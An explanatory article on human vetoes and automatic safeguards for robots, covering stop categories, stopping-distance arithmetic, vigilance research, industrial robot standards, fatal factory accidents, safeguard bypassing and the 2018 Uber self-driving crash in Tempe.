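# Human oversight as a safeguard against dangerous robot movements

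## What it means for a person to veto a robot's movement

Human oversight of robots means having a person watch or direct a machine, with the power to refuse, halt or override a movement before it does harm. Factories, hospitals and self-driving car companies use some version of it, usually alongside limits that the machine enforces automatically.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) gives a small example of a veto, describing second by second a video from a dance workshop on 6 February 2024. A dancer moved close to a robot arm while one person ran the software from a console and another, the "red button operator", watched with her hand over a button that cuts the arm's power. Twelve seconds into the video, the operator began to follow the tip of the robot arm with her eyes as it moved lower. At 20 seconds, the dancer pulled both arms in and glanced at the operator, while the man at the console made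 a concerned noise and stood up. At 27 seconds, the tip reached its highest point and turned quickly toward the dancer's legs. Two seconds later it came close to the dancer's left thigh, the operator pressed the button, and the robot arm froze with a loud clunk. The operator said "sorry", and someone in the audience remarked "very close".

Her circumstances were favourable because she had one robot to watch, her hand was already in place, and the people around her had shown alarm several seconds before the arm changed direction.

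### Four forms of veto

A human veto is a person's power to keep a robot from starting or finishing a movement. This power can belong to an operator, who directs the robot's movements, or to a supervisor, who watches a robot that moves by itself and can stop it or take over. The woman at the workshop was a supervisor, whatever her title. The dancer, who was at risk of being hurt, had no button to stop the robot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI systems that act on their surroundings, separates affected people from operators because affected people can suffer the consequences without having any part in running the machine.

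A person can veto a movement before it starts by withholding approval. The robot waits until the person approves, which gives them time to think, but they have to judge a plan rather than a movement they can see. A person can also give permission that lasts only while they hold a control, such as the enabling switch on a factory robot's hand-held controller. The robot stops when they let go.

In an interruption, the robot moves without prior approval and a person steps in to halt it, as with the red button. During the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor in the front passenger seat pressed a button to stop the car as a delivery truck ahead began backing up, according to Carrier Management (2025). In a takeover, the person assumes direct control. This is the most demanding kind of veto, because the person has to end the robot's course of action and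 then supply a better one.

If the person is distracted, a robot that needs approval or held permission stays still, while one that relies on interruption or takeover keeps moving. Approval looks like the safest arrangement in this respect, but it tends not to last. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, describes how people commonly begin by approving each action, then monitor a stream of actions, and end up reading a summary afterwards. People stop checking a system that is usually right, and once the machine works in seconds, somebody removes the approval step because it slows the work down. The paper's examples are software patches, which a company can undo. Rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object that the robot has damaged, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical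 AI*, so a person who only reads a summary afterwards has no veto over the movement.

### Four conditions for a veto to work

Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A veto prevents harm only if the person perceives the danger, judges it correctly and acts in time, and the stop command then reaches the motors and leaves the robot in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm.

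A 2021 injury at Tesla's Austin factory involved failures of both perception and timing. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, relays an account from the news outlet The Information, which cited two unnamed witnesses. An engineer began work on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood from the back and arm. Another worker then hit an emergency stop, and the engineer got free. Because the stop came after contact, it could only limit the injury. A limit that kept the arm still whenever a person stood within reach would not have depended on anyone knowing which robots were on.

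A person's judgement of a robot's movement is hard to observe. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) recorded the faces of five people as a robot made mistakes in front of them. Some reactions to a correct action, such as the robot moving away from a bin after placing a pipe in it, closely resembled reactions to an error, such as the robot pushing the same bin with the pipe. The faces began to change an average of 0.02 seconds before the error started, but the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so some reactions came well before the error and others seconds after it. Five people are a very small sample, and changing expression is not the same as pressing a button to stop the robot. Even so, the spread is a reason to distrust any safety case that rests on an average reaction time.

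Sometimes everyone present can see that a robot should stop, but nobody has a quick way to stop it. In March 2026 a dancing humanoid robot at a hot pot restaurant in San Jose, California, knocked over tableware and smashed plates. Three workers had to restrain it, and one held it by the scruff of the neck while searching her phone, presumably for the controls in the robot's app, as Futurism's *Smashing Plates* describes. The restaurant chain, Haidilao, said in a statement included in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* that the robot "was not malfunctioning" and was performing a preprogrammed routine too close to a table, at a guest's request. The staff could easily see the problem and judge that the robot should stop, but they had no stop control within reach.

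Even a stop that reaches the motors may be dangerous. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that halting a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, an arm that freezes while holding a heavy load above someone's head has stopped without reaching a safe state. The article advises engineers to define an approved exit for each action, test it by withdrawing permission at random points, and document how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, the part that produces the movement. It also distinguishes safety from authorization. A movement can be safe but unauthorized, so a person may have good reason to veto it even when no sensor would register a fault.

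### Three ways for a robot to stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, classes this as an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm can leave its programmed path. The company's robots stop this way when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. The workshop arm, which lost power and froze, behaved in much the same way.

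In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while the arm slows down along its programmed path, and lose it once the arm stands still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but drive power stays on afterwards, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains. Cutting power at once relies very little on the control software, which may be what has failed, but it leaves the arm's final movement uncontrolled. A controlled stop keeps the arm on a known path but requires a working controller.

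A person and a sensor can trigger the same kind of stop. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a presence sensor triggers, can each be a category 0 or category 1 stop. The motors respond the same way in either case, but what has to happen before the stop differs.

### Automatic limits

An automatic limit is a constraint on speed, force, distance or position that a machine enforces without a human decision. Some limits, such as a speed cap, always apply and do not need to detect danger. Others respond to an event, as when a scanner detects a person and triggers a protective stop. Safety filters are software limits that adjust each command before the robot carries it out. An event-driven limit replaces a person's perception with a sensor and their judgement with a rule, but it still needs a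 stop that reaches the motors and leaves the robot in a safe state.

An automated veto can stop a robot quickly. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a system that uses cameras to stop a robot whenever someone walks from a low-risk zone into a high-risk one. The researchers ran 20 such crossings with one person in the scene and 20 with two. The average stop time was below 85.8 milliseconds, their estimate of the time to collision in the worst case. Their reference figure for stopping the robot by disconnecting its power was 400 milliseconds. The system was faster because a control loop held the arm in its last position, without waiting for the power to drain away. The researchers concluded that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time, but an average can't establish that. The measured times also exclude any camera delay, because timing started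 only when the system sent out its detection.

Automatic limits fall short because they enforce only what somebody thought to specify, using only what the sensors detect. Luo and colleagues note that even an automated check of whether a gripper has grasped an object can miss what it does not sense. The supervisor at the workshop could use the dancer's folded arms and a colleague's worried noise as cues, and few engineers would have written a rule for either.

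### Stopping distance

Whether a veto comes in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. The stopping distance is how far the robot travels between the first sign of danger and standstill:

d = v(t_person + t_machine) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t_person is the time the person needs to notice, decide and press, t_machine is the delay before braking begins, and a is the rate of braking. The robot continues at speed v during both delays. It then brakes steadily, taking v/a seconds to stop and averaging half its initial speed, which gives the last term.

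Suppose the person takes 1.0 second to react, the machine takes 0.2 seconds, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². The right-hand column below shows the same case with the person replaced by a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds.

| Robot speed | Distance with a person | Distance with a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.09 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.0 m |

At 1.5 m/s, the person's one-second reaction time accounts for 1.5 m of the 2.4 m. Brakes twice as strong would save only about 0.3 m, while the sensor would save roughly 1.35 m. The same formula gives the maximum safe speed for a given distance. If someone stands half a metre from the robot, a supervisor with these reactions can protect them only when the robot moves at no more than about 0.39 m/s. With the sensor, the limit rises to about 0.94 m/s. A speed cap can therefore make a human veto feasible.

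One second is also optimistic, because it assumes the supervisor is already looking at the right part of the robot. If the reaction came 2.21 seconds later, which is one standard deviation in the facial-reaction study, the robot would travel another 3.3 m at the higher speed.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, can use manual shutdown if the process can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

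### Why watching a reliable machine dulls attention

The arithmetic holds only if the supervisor is paying attention, and research since the Second World War gives little reason to count on that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In the laboratory, he found that people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, with a robust decline after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the next 75 years of work in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth had already found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals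 and the slowing of responses.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Early experiments gave evidence for both. Klein and Feltmate add that some watchers may stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms and is hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two. The difference matters in practice for robots. An alarm may help a supervisor who has looked away. Another supervisor may see the movement but hesitate to stop it; even the woman at the workshop apologised for pressing the button. That supervisor needs a stop that causes little disruption when it turns out to be unnecessary.

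Bainbridge argued from the half-hour finding that if nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults, an automatic alarm has to detect them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is working. Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use and operators need time to understand what the process is doing. Operators of manually run plants would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to gain that understanding. A person who must take over suddenly has to act on minimal information while the machine is behaving unusually.

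*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation complacency as expecting the technology to work without knowing whether it will, and automation bias as relying on it without actively checking it. The paper also describes the "lumberjack analogy", in which routine performance improves as the level of automation rises, but people become much worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and found that the effect is hard to reduce through training.

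Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its significant changes followed a rule. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and volunteers responded more slowly after longer gaps. The estimated difference in response time between the shortest and longest gaps was about a quarter of a second, in which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel nearly 0.4 m. Accuracy was about 90% regardless of the gap, but the analysis left out the roughly one trial in ten that drew no response, so the results don't show whether longer gaps led to more misses. Unlike in the classic studies, responses did not slow over the session as a whole, and a break halfway through may have helped.

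## The factory robot: hand-held stop controls, fences and sensors

Most industrial robots work inside a cell, a fenced area that people stay out of while the arm is running. Technicians first have to program the arm, usually by moving it to one position after another and storing each position, which engineers call teaching. They control the arm with a teach pendant, a portable unit with direction keys and a stop button. To see exactly where a gripper meets a part, a technician may have to stand within the arm's reach while its motors have power.

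Inattention is less of a problem here than for someone waiting for a rare fault, because the technician commands every movement and watches the result. The arm may still move in a way the technician did not intend. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes a common misunderstanding about direction, in which a worker commands a movement to the left and the arm goes right, for example because it hangs from an overhead mount.

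### Teaching a robot from inside its reach

DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how the controls work. The technician first turns a lockable switch to manual mode, which caps the arm's speed and allows the fence gate to stay open. They then squeeze the enabling switch on the pendant to its middle position and hold it there, which allows movement but does not start it. The arm moves only while they also hold down a direction key. This is called hold-to-run control.

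The enabling switch has three positions because a frightened person may either let go or grip harder. *Operation of enabling switches*, a manual for these devices, reproduces a note from the US robot standard that refers to tests in which people reacted to an emergency in these two ways. With a two-position button, a person whose hand clenched would keep pressing it, and the arm would keep moving. On a three-position switch, squeezing past the middle position withdraws permission to move, just as letting go does. DGUV adds that permission must not return when the hand relaxes and the switch passes back through the middle. Since February 2007, the US standard has allowed only the three-position type on new robots.

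A technician holding an enabling switch therefore has less to do than someone reaching for a red button. According to *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* by IDEC, which makes these switches, the device uses the startle reflex to stop the machine, so the technician doesn't have to make a decision. But the technician does have to be startled. If the arm approaches from behind and the technician's grip doesn't change, the switch still allows the robot to move.

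Hold-to-run control is weaker by design because its signals do not have to pass through fail-safe circuits. A fault in the direction key could therefore let the arm start as soon as someone squeezes the enabling switch. DGUV advises employers to mention this risk in training.

The speed cap gives the technician time to react. In manual mode the robot's tool mount may travel at no more than 250 mm/s, or 25 cm per second. Although a slow arm can still push hard, DGUV considers that a person generally risks only a bump at this speed. It recommends going slower wherever the arm could crush or shear something.

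Technicians sometimes have to test a program at full speed with the safeguards open. A separate manual mode allows this if the technician makes an additional selection, keeps the enabling switch and hold-to-run key pressed, and has a protected place to stand. A position limit can provide that place by keeping the arm at least half a metre from the fence. The high-speed option expires if nobody uses the enabling switch for five minutes. Without the speed cap, the technician is much less able to stop the arm in time, so the position limit matters much more.

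The pendant also has an emergency stop, a red button on a yellow background. Pressing it normally stops dangerous movement throughout the system, including in machines other than the robot. Releasing the button must not restart anything.

These controls mainly protect the person holding them. DGUV's guidance is based on the programmer being alone in the danger zone. If anyone else has to be there, it calls for extra measures, such as more enabling switches. A pendant also offers no protection against a robot it does not control. In a fatal accident that Michigan State University investigated, a worker took the pendant for the robot in Cell 3 into the neighbouring Cell 2, apparently by stepping over a lowered safety door. The access gates to Cells 1 and 2 were closed, with their interlocks in place. While she worked on the robot from Cell 3, another robot entered from Cell 1, carrying a part.

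The person holding a robot's controls can also start the movement that kills them. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a 1994 accident in which a worker was holding the robot controls while adjusting a machine for a different wheel size. He apparently activated the robot while bending over a wheel to check the settings. The robot came in to remove the wheel and crushed him against it.

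### Why the stop circuits are separate from the robot's program

A fault in the controller that moves the arm may cause an unexpected movement. If the stop button worked only through that controller, the same fault could disable the stop. DGUV notes that the program written for production tasks does not normally meet the requirements for safety functions, which need an independent system that can override that program.

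The safety system usually has two channels that check each other, so a single fault does not remove the protection. The signals from the enabling switch must not travel over an ordinary data connection. The emergency stop is part of a closed circuit, and any break in it stops the system. Unplugging a pendant therefore stops everything unless the plant has fitted a temporary bypass. DGUV warns that a bypass button may stick, or that somebody may jam it for convenience, and recommends a timer that ends the bypass after a few minutes.

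The separation is not complete, because a controlled stop still relies on the drive electronics, which are not normally suitable for safety functions. If they fail when someone presses the button, the arm might coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely, partly because such faults would usually show up during production. A safety-rated timer covers the remaining risk by cutting the power when the time allowed for braking ends, and newer controllers also check that the arm is slowing as it should.

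### What ISO 10218:2025 expects of each function

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition generally required every safety-related control function to meet the same reliability level, performance level d. The 2025 edition sets the level separately for each function, as Matthias Umbreit, who sits on robotics standards committees, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

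| Safety function | Intended result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions covered by the protective device cease | d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | The robot stays at or below a set speed, at most 250 mm/s | d |

The levels are defaults from an informative annex, and a designer can choose different ones after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The emergency stop, protective stop and reduced speed are mandatory, but the enabling function is mandatory only under certain conditions.

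A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, defines each performance level as a range of average rates of dangerous failures, meaning faults that would prevent the function from working when someone needs it. The range is one to three dangerous failures per million hours at level c, and 0.1 to one at level d. In a thousand cells running day and night, we would expect about 9 to 26 such failures a year at level c and about 1 to 9 at level d.

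These rates cover only the equipment, not the supervisor. An emergency stop circuit at the least reliable end of level c that staff test once a month would be out of order about 0.1% of the time. A supervisor who missed even one emergency in ten would cause far more failures than the circuit, so a better circuit would barely change the outcome.

This helps to explain why standards treat the emergency stop as a backup. Under the general standards for machine safety, designers should first remove the hazard, then add safeguards against whatever remains, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The emergency stop supplements these measures and may not replace any of them, because it does nothing until somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button. By then, the other measures have usually failed or were never there. The lower default level fits this supporting role.

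The new edition also requires a separate "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, this is partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch. DGUV notes that braking with the power cut wears out the brakes, so frequent emergency stops can shorten their life.

### Fences, force limits and safe distances

The simplest automatic safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, even if nobody has noticed the person coming in. However, the interlock detects only whether the gate is open, so it cannot by itself show that the cell is empty when the gate closes again.

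Other sensors have a similar weakness. In one accident described in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. The standard precaution is lockout, in which workers disconnect the power and secure the switch with their own padlocks so nobody else can restart the machine while they are inside.

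Fences do not suit jobs in which people and robots share a workspace, so engineers can limit the force of any contact instead. Some robots are too light and slow to do much damage, while others have sensors in their joints that slow or stop the arm when it meets resistance. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes a passing blow, where the body part can move away, from clamping, where it cannot. The standard limits both force and pressure. Force matters most when a broad surface, such as a padded arm, hits someone, and pressure matters most when an edge or point does. OSHA says earlier US guidance set its limits to avoid pain and ruled out contact with the face, temples and throat as far as possible.

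The danger a robot poses depends as much on its tool and workpiece as on its arm. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight robot arm with sharp tools, including a screwdriver and a knife. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. A robot sold as safe for shared work can therefore become unsafe when a company fits it with a blade.

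The other option is to prevent contact by keeping a minimum distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified notation, the required separation S is:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C + Z

The earlier stopping distance covered only the robot's travel. This formula adds the distance the person walks, on the cautious assumption that they keep walking straight towards the arm until it stops. The table gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds.

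| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(t_r + t_s) | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r t_r | How far the arm moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| B | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z | Allowances for how far someone can reach into the sensing area before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.20 m |
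| S | Required separation | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.1 m. Slowing the robot still helps, because a slower arm also stops sooner and leaves the person less time to walk. If the same arm moved at 0.25 m/s and braked equally hard, the required separation would fall to about 0.5 m. Many systems therefore have an outer zone in which the robot slows and an inner zone in which it stops.

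If a supervisor had to do the sensor's job, taking 1.0 second to react with a further 0.2 seconds of machine delay, the separation would grow to almost 4 m. Few people could work alongside a robot at that distance. The sensor also has a limitation, because its separation distance depends on an assumed walking speed. A person running at 3 m/s would need about 1.65 m, so a system set for 1.1 m would stop too late.

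### The death of 29 March 2018

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, summarises an OSHA record of a death in a cell with three robots. A 63-year-old employee entered the cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor, then told the robot operator to restart the equipment so that the employee could watch the robots run and confirm that the problem was fixed. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee entered one robot's space. The robot moved down, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the employee's skull.

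The operator restarted the robots at the victim's request, and so knew that the victim meant to watch them. The summary does not include where the operator was, what the operator could see, or whether a stop button was within reach. It is also unclear from the summary whether the victim watched the first two cycles from inside the cell, and whether the cell had a fence or a working gate switch.

Even a watchful operator might not have had time to react. At 1 m/s, an arm half a metre above someone's head reaches it in half a second, and after two normal cycles the operator had no reason to expect trouble. An emergency stop would have helped only if the operator had noticed the victim stepping forward and acted before the arm came down.

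An interlocked gate would have stopped the robots if the victim had to open it to get in, but not if the victim was already inside the fence. Lockout would have kept the robots still, but the purpose of the restart was to watch them move. A force limit would have needed to be very low, because the victim's head was trapped against a pointed probe.

Manual mode would have offered more protection. The arm would have been limited to 250 mm/s, giving the victim more time to react, and the victim could have stopped it by letting go of a hand-held enabling switch or clenching it. But the victim would have had to notice the arm first, and a slow test might not have shown whether the sensor worked at production speed.

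A sensor covering the space around each robot, such as a scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat, is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the death. It would have triggered a protective stop when someone entered that space and prevented a restart until they left, regardless of where the victim had been standing beforehand or what the operator could see. A viewing position outside the fence would also have worked if the victim had stayed there.

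A death on 2 December 2024 shows why sensors need to keep detecting a person after they have entered a robot's enclosure. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how an 18-year-old worker went into an enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. A coworker who did not know that anyone was inside then cancelled the stop by resetting the machine from the control panel. Lockout or a sensor that monitored the whole enclosure would have prevented the reset.

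Lockout relies on people following a procedure while production is stopped. In June 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator was fatally crushed at a car parts plant in Alabama after entering a cell with three coworkers to clear a sensor fault. Two supervisors were among those who went in, according to the *Decision and Order* of the OSHRC, the US commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations. The company, Ajin, had written rules requiring lockout before entry, and the cell had a gate interlock that deactivated the robots. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) reports that the case ended with $1.3 million in penalties.

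### When robots injure people

A notable share of robot deaths happen while workers are dealing with sensor faults and similar interruptions. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Twenty-four of the deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specified the kind of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

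The share of deaths that occurred during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Some of that increase may only reflect fuller records, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011 and short descriptions are more likely to omit what the victim was doing.

Non-fatal accidents follow a broadly similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. About 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was operating. The researchers associate this last group with abnormal tasks, such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly. OSHA's manual cites earlier studies in Sweden and Japan that also found many accidents during programming, testing, set-up and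 repair.

These percentages understate how dangerous each hour of such work is, because robots spend most of their time in normal production. If maintenance accounted for 43% of accidents but took up an assumed 5% of a robot's hours, an hour of maintenance would be about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else. Maintenance is more dangerous partly because workers go inside the fences that keep people away from the robot during production.

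Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including access to dangerous places. This does not establish what would have prevented them. A worker who reaches into a running cell takes a risk, but can do so only if there is a way in that does not stop the robot.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US OSHA severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, but does not divide the injuries by phase of work. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The paper recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since a scanner set to detect a whole person may miss a hand.

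*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injury claims so far. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades. The researchers suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, though the study did not test this. About a fifth of the claims involved overexertion, such as strains from lifting parts, which no stop control would prevent. At least 31% involved robots without a cage and 14% robots with one, but the other 55% had too little information to classify.

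### Do people bypass fences and sensors?

The main practical objection to automatic safeguards is that workers disable them because they slow the job down, and the evidence supports this. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals in Germany. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. Half knew of resulting accidents or near accidents. The figures are estimates from volunteers and cover all kinds of machinery, so the rate for robots could be higher or lower.

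When asked which tasks most often lead people to bypass safeguards, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52% set-up and 51% repair. Many of the recorded accidents also happen during these tasks. Safeguards are therefore most likely to be bypassed when people most need them, and a safety case that assumes every gate switch is working will underestimate the risk of maintenance work.

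Some maintenance work cannot be done with the power off. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* quotes a speaker's estimate that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point. If technicians have no safe way to watch the machine move, they have a strong reason to bypass the gate switch. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* names shortcomings in the machine's safety concept as the most common reason for bypassing safeguards.

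A human veto is a poor substitute for a gate switch that someone has disabled, because the people in the cell then depend on a colleague at the control panel who may not know they are there. The objection is a better argument for safeguards that let people do their work. Manual mode does this by replacing the closed gate with a speed cap and an enabling switch, so a technician can watch the arm move without running it at full speed.

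People seem to bypass safeguards less often when the safeguards are less obstructive. In the German survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked gates. Only 15% said so of protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which generally hinder work less, according to DGUV. Speed and separation monitoring could have a similar advantage, because a robot that slows when someone approaches interrupts production less than one that stops.

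Managers also influence whether safeguards stay in place. Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypassing. In companies that tolerated it, people had bypassed safeguards on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. The same people supplied both answers, so the survey cannot show that tolerance caused the difference. Safety News Alert describes a factory that OSHA inspected in 2015, where management had disabled the devices that should have stopped the robots when someone opened the cage. Employees said they had been specifically taught how to bypass them.

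## The self-driving car: a driver at the wheel, then staff at a distance

At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres in one second. A factory arm in manual mode would take 80 seconds to travel that far. Public roads also have no fence, so companies developing self-driving cars cannot keep people out of the car's way. They began by putting a trained person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. Some have since removed that person and rely on the car's software, with remote staff who help when the car gets stuck. Each arrangement has had a serious crash with records detailed enough to compare the timing of the human veto with that of the car's own responses.

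### Tempe: 5.6 seconds from detection to impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own automated driving system. Uber called the woman in the driver's seat a vehicle operator, but the car was driving itself and her job was to supervise it. Her instructions were to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

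The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car first detected the pedestrian by radar, then tracked her mainly by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
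| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering plan no longer works |
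| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not use her steady progress across the road to predict where she would go next. It treated an "other" object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. The label "pedestrian" might have helped, but the software never applied it and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its vehicle operators had occasionally encountered people crossing roads that way.

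When the software finally registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it added the pause to give the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over. But the car did not alert her until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

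The pause was one of several restrictions on the car's automatic braking, which show that automatic limits can restrain protective actions as well as dangerous ones. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. If braking within those caps could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard merely to soften it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But the cap on build-up meant the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved little so late in the sequence.

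### Where the supervisor was looking

Uber relied on the supervisor to compensate for these restrictions. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and a camera in the car recorded her face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the pedestrian, and ended about 1 second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

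She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet had recorded no interaction since she re-engaged the system 19 minutes earlier.

An attentive supervisor would probably have had enough time to respond. The car came out of a curve 74 m and 3.9 seconds before impact, and streetlights lit the area. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing similar to the pedestrian's from 194 m before the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

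The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The stopping distance formula therefore gives about 22 m, which left the supervisor 52 m, or 2.6 seconds, to react. When she looked up, the car was about 18 m from the point of impact and needed about 20 m to stop, even if she reacted instantly.

### The braking system that Uber had switched off

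The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the two companies' reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. These were engineering problems, whereas many factory workers bypass a gate switch only because it is inconvenient. Uber had solved both by the time it resumed testing nine months later, having moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

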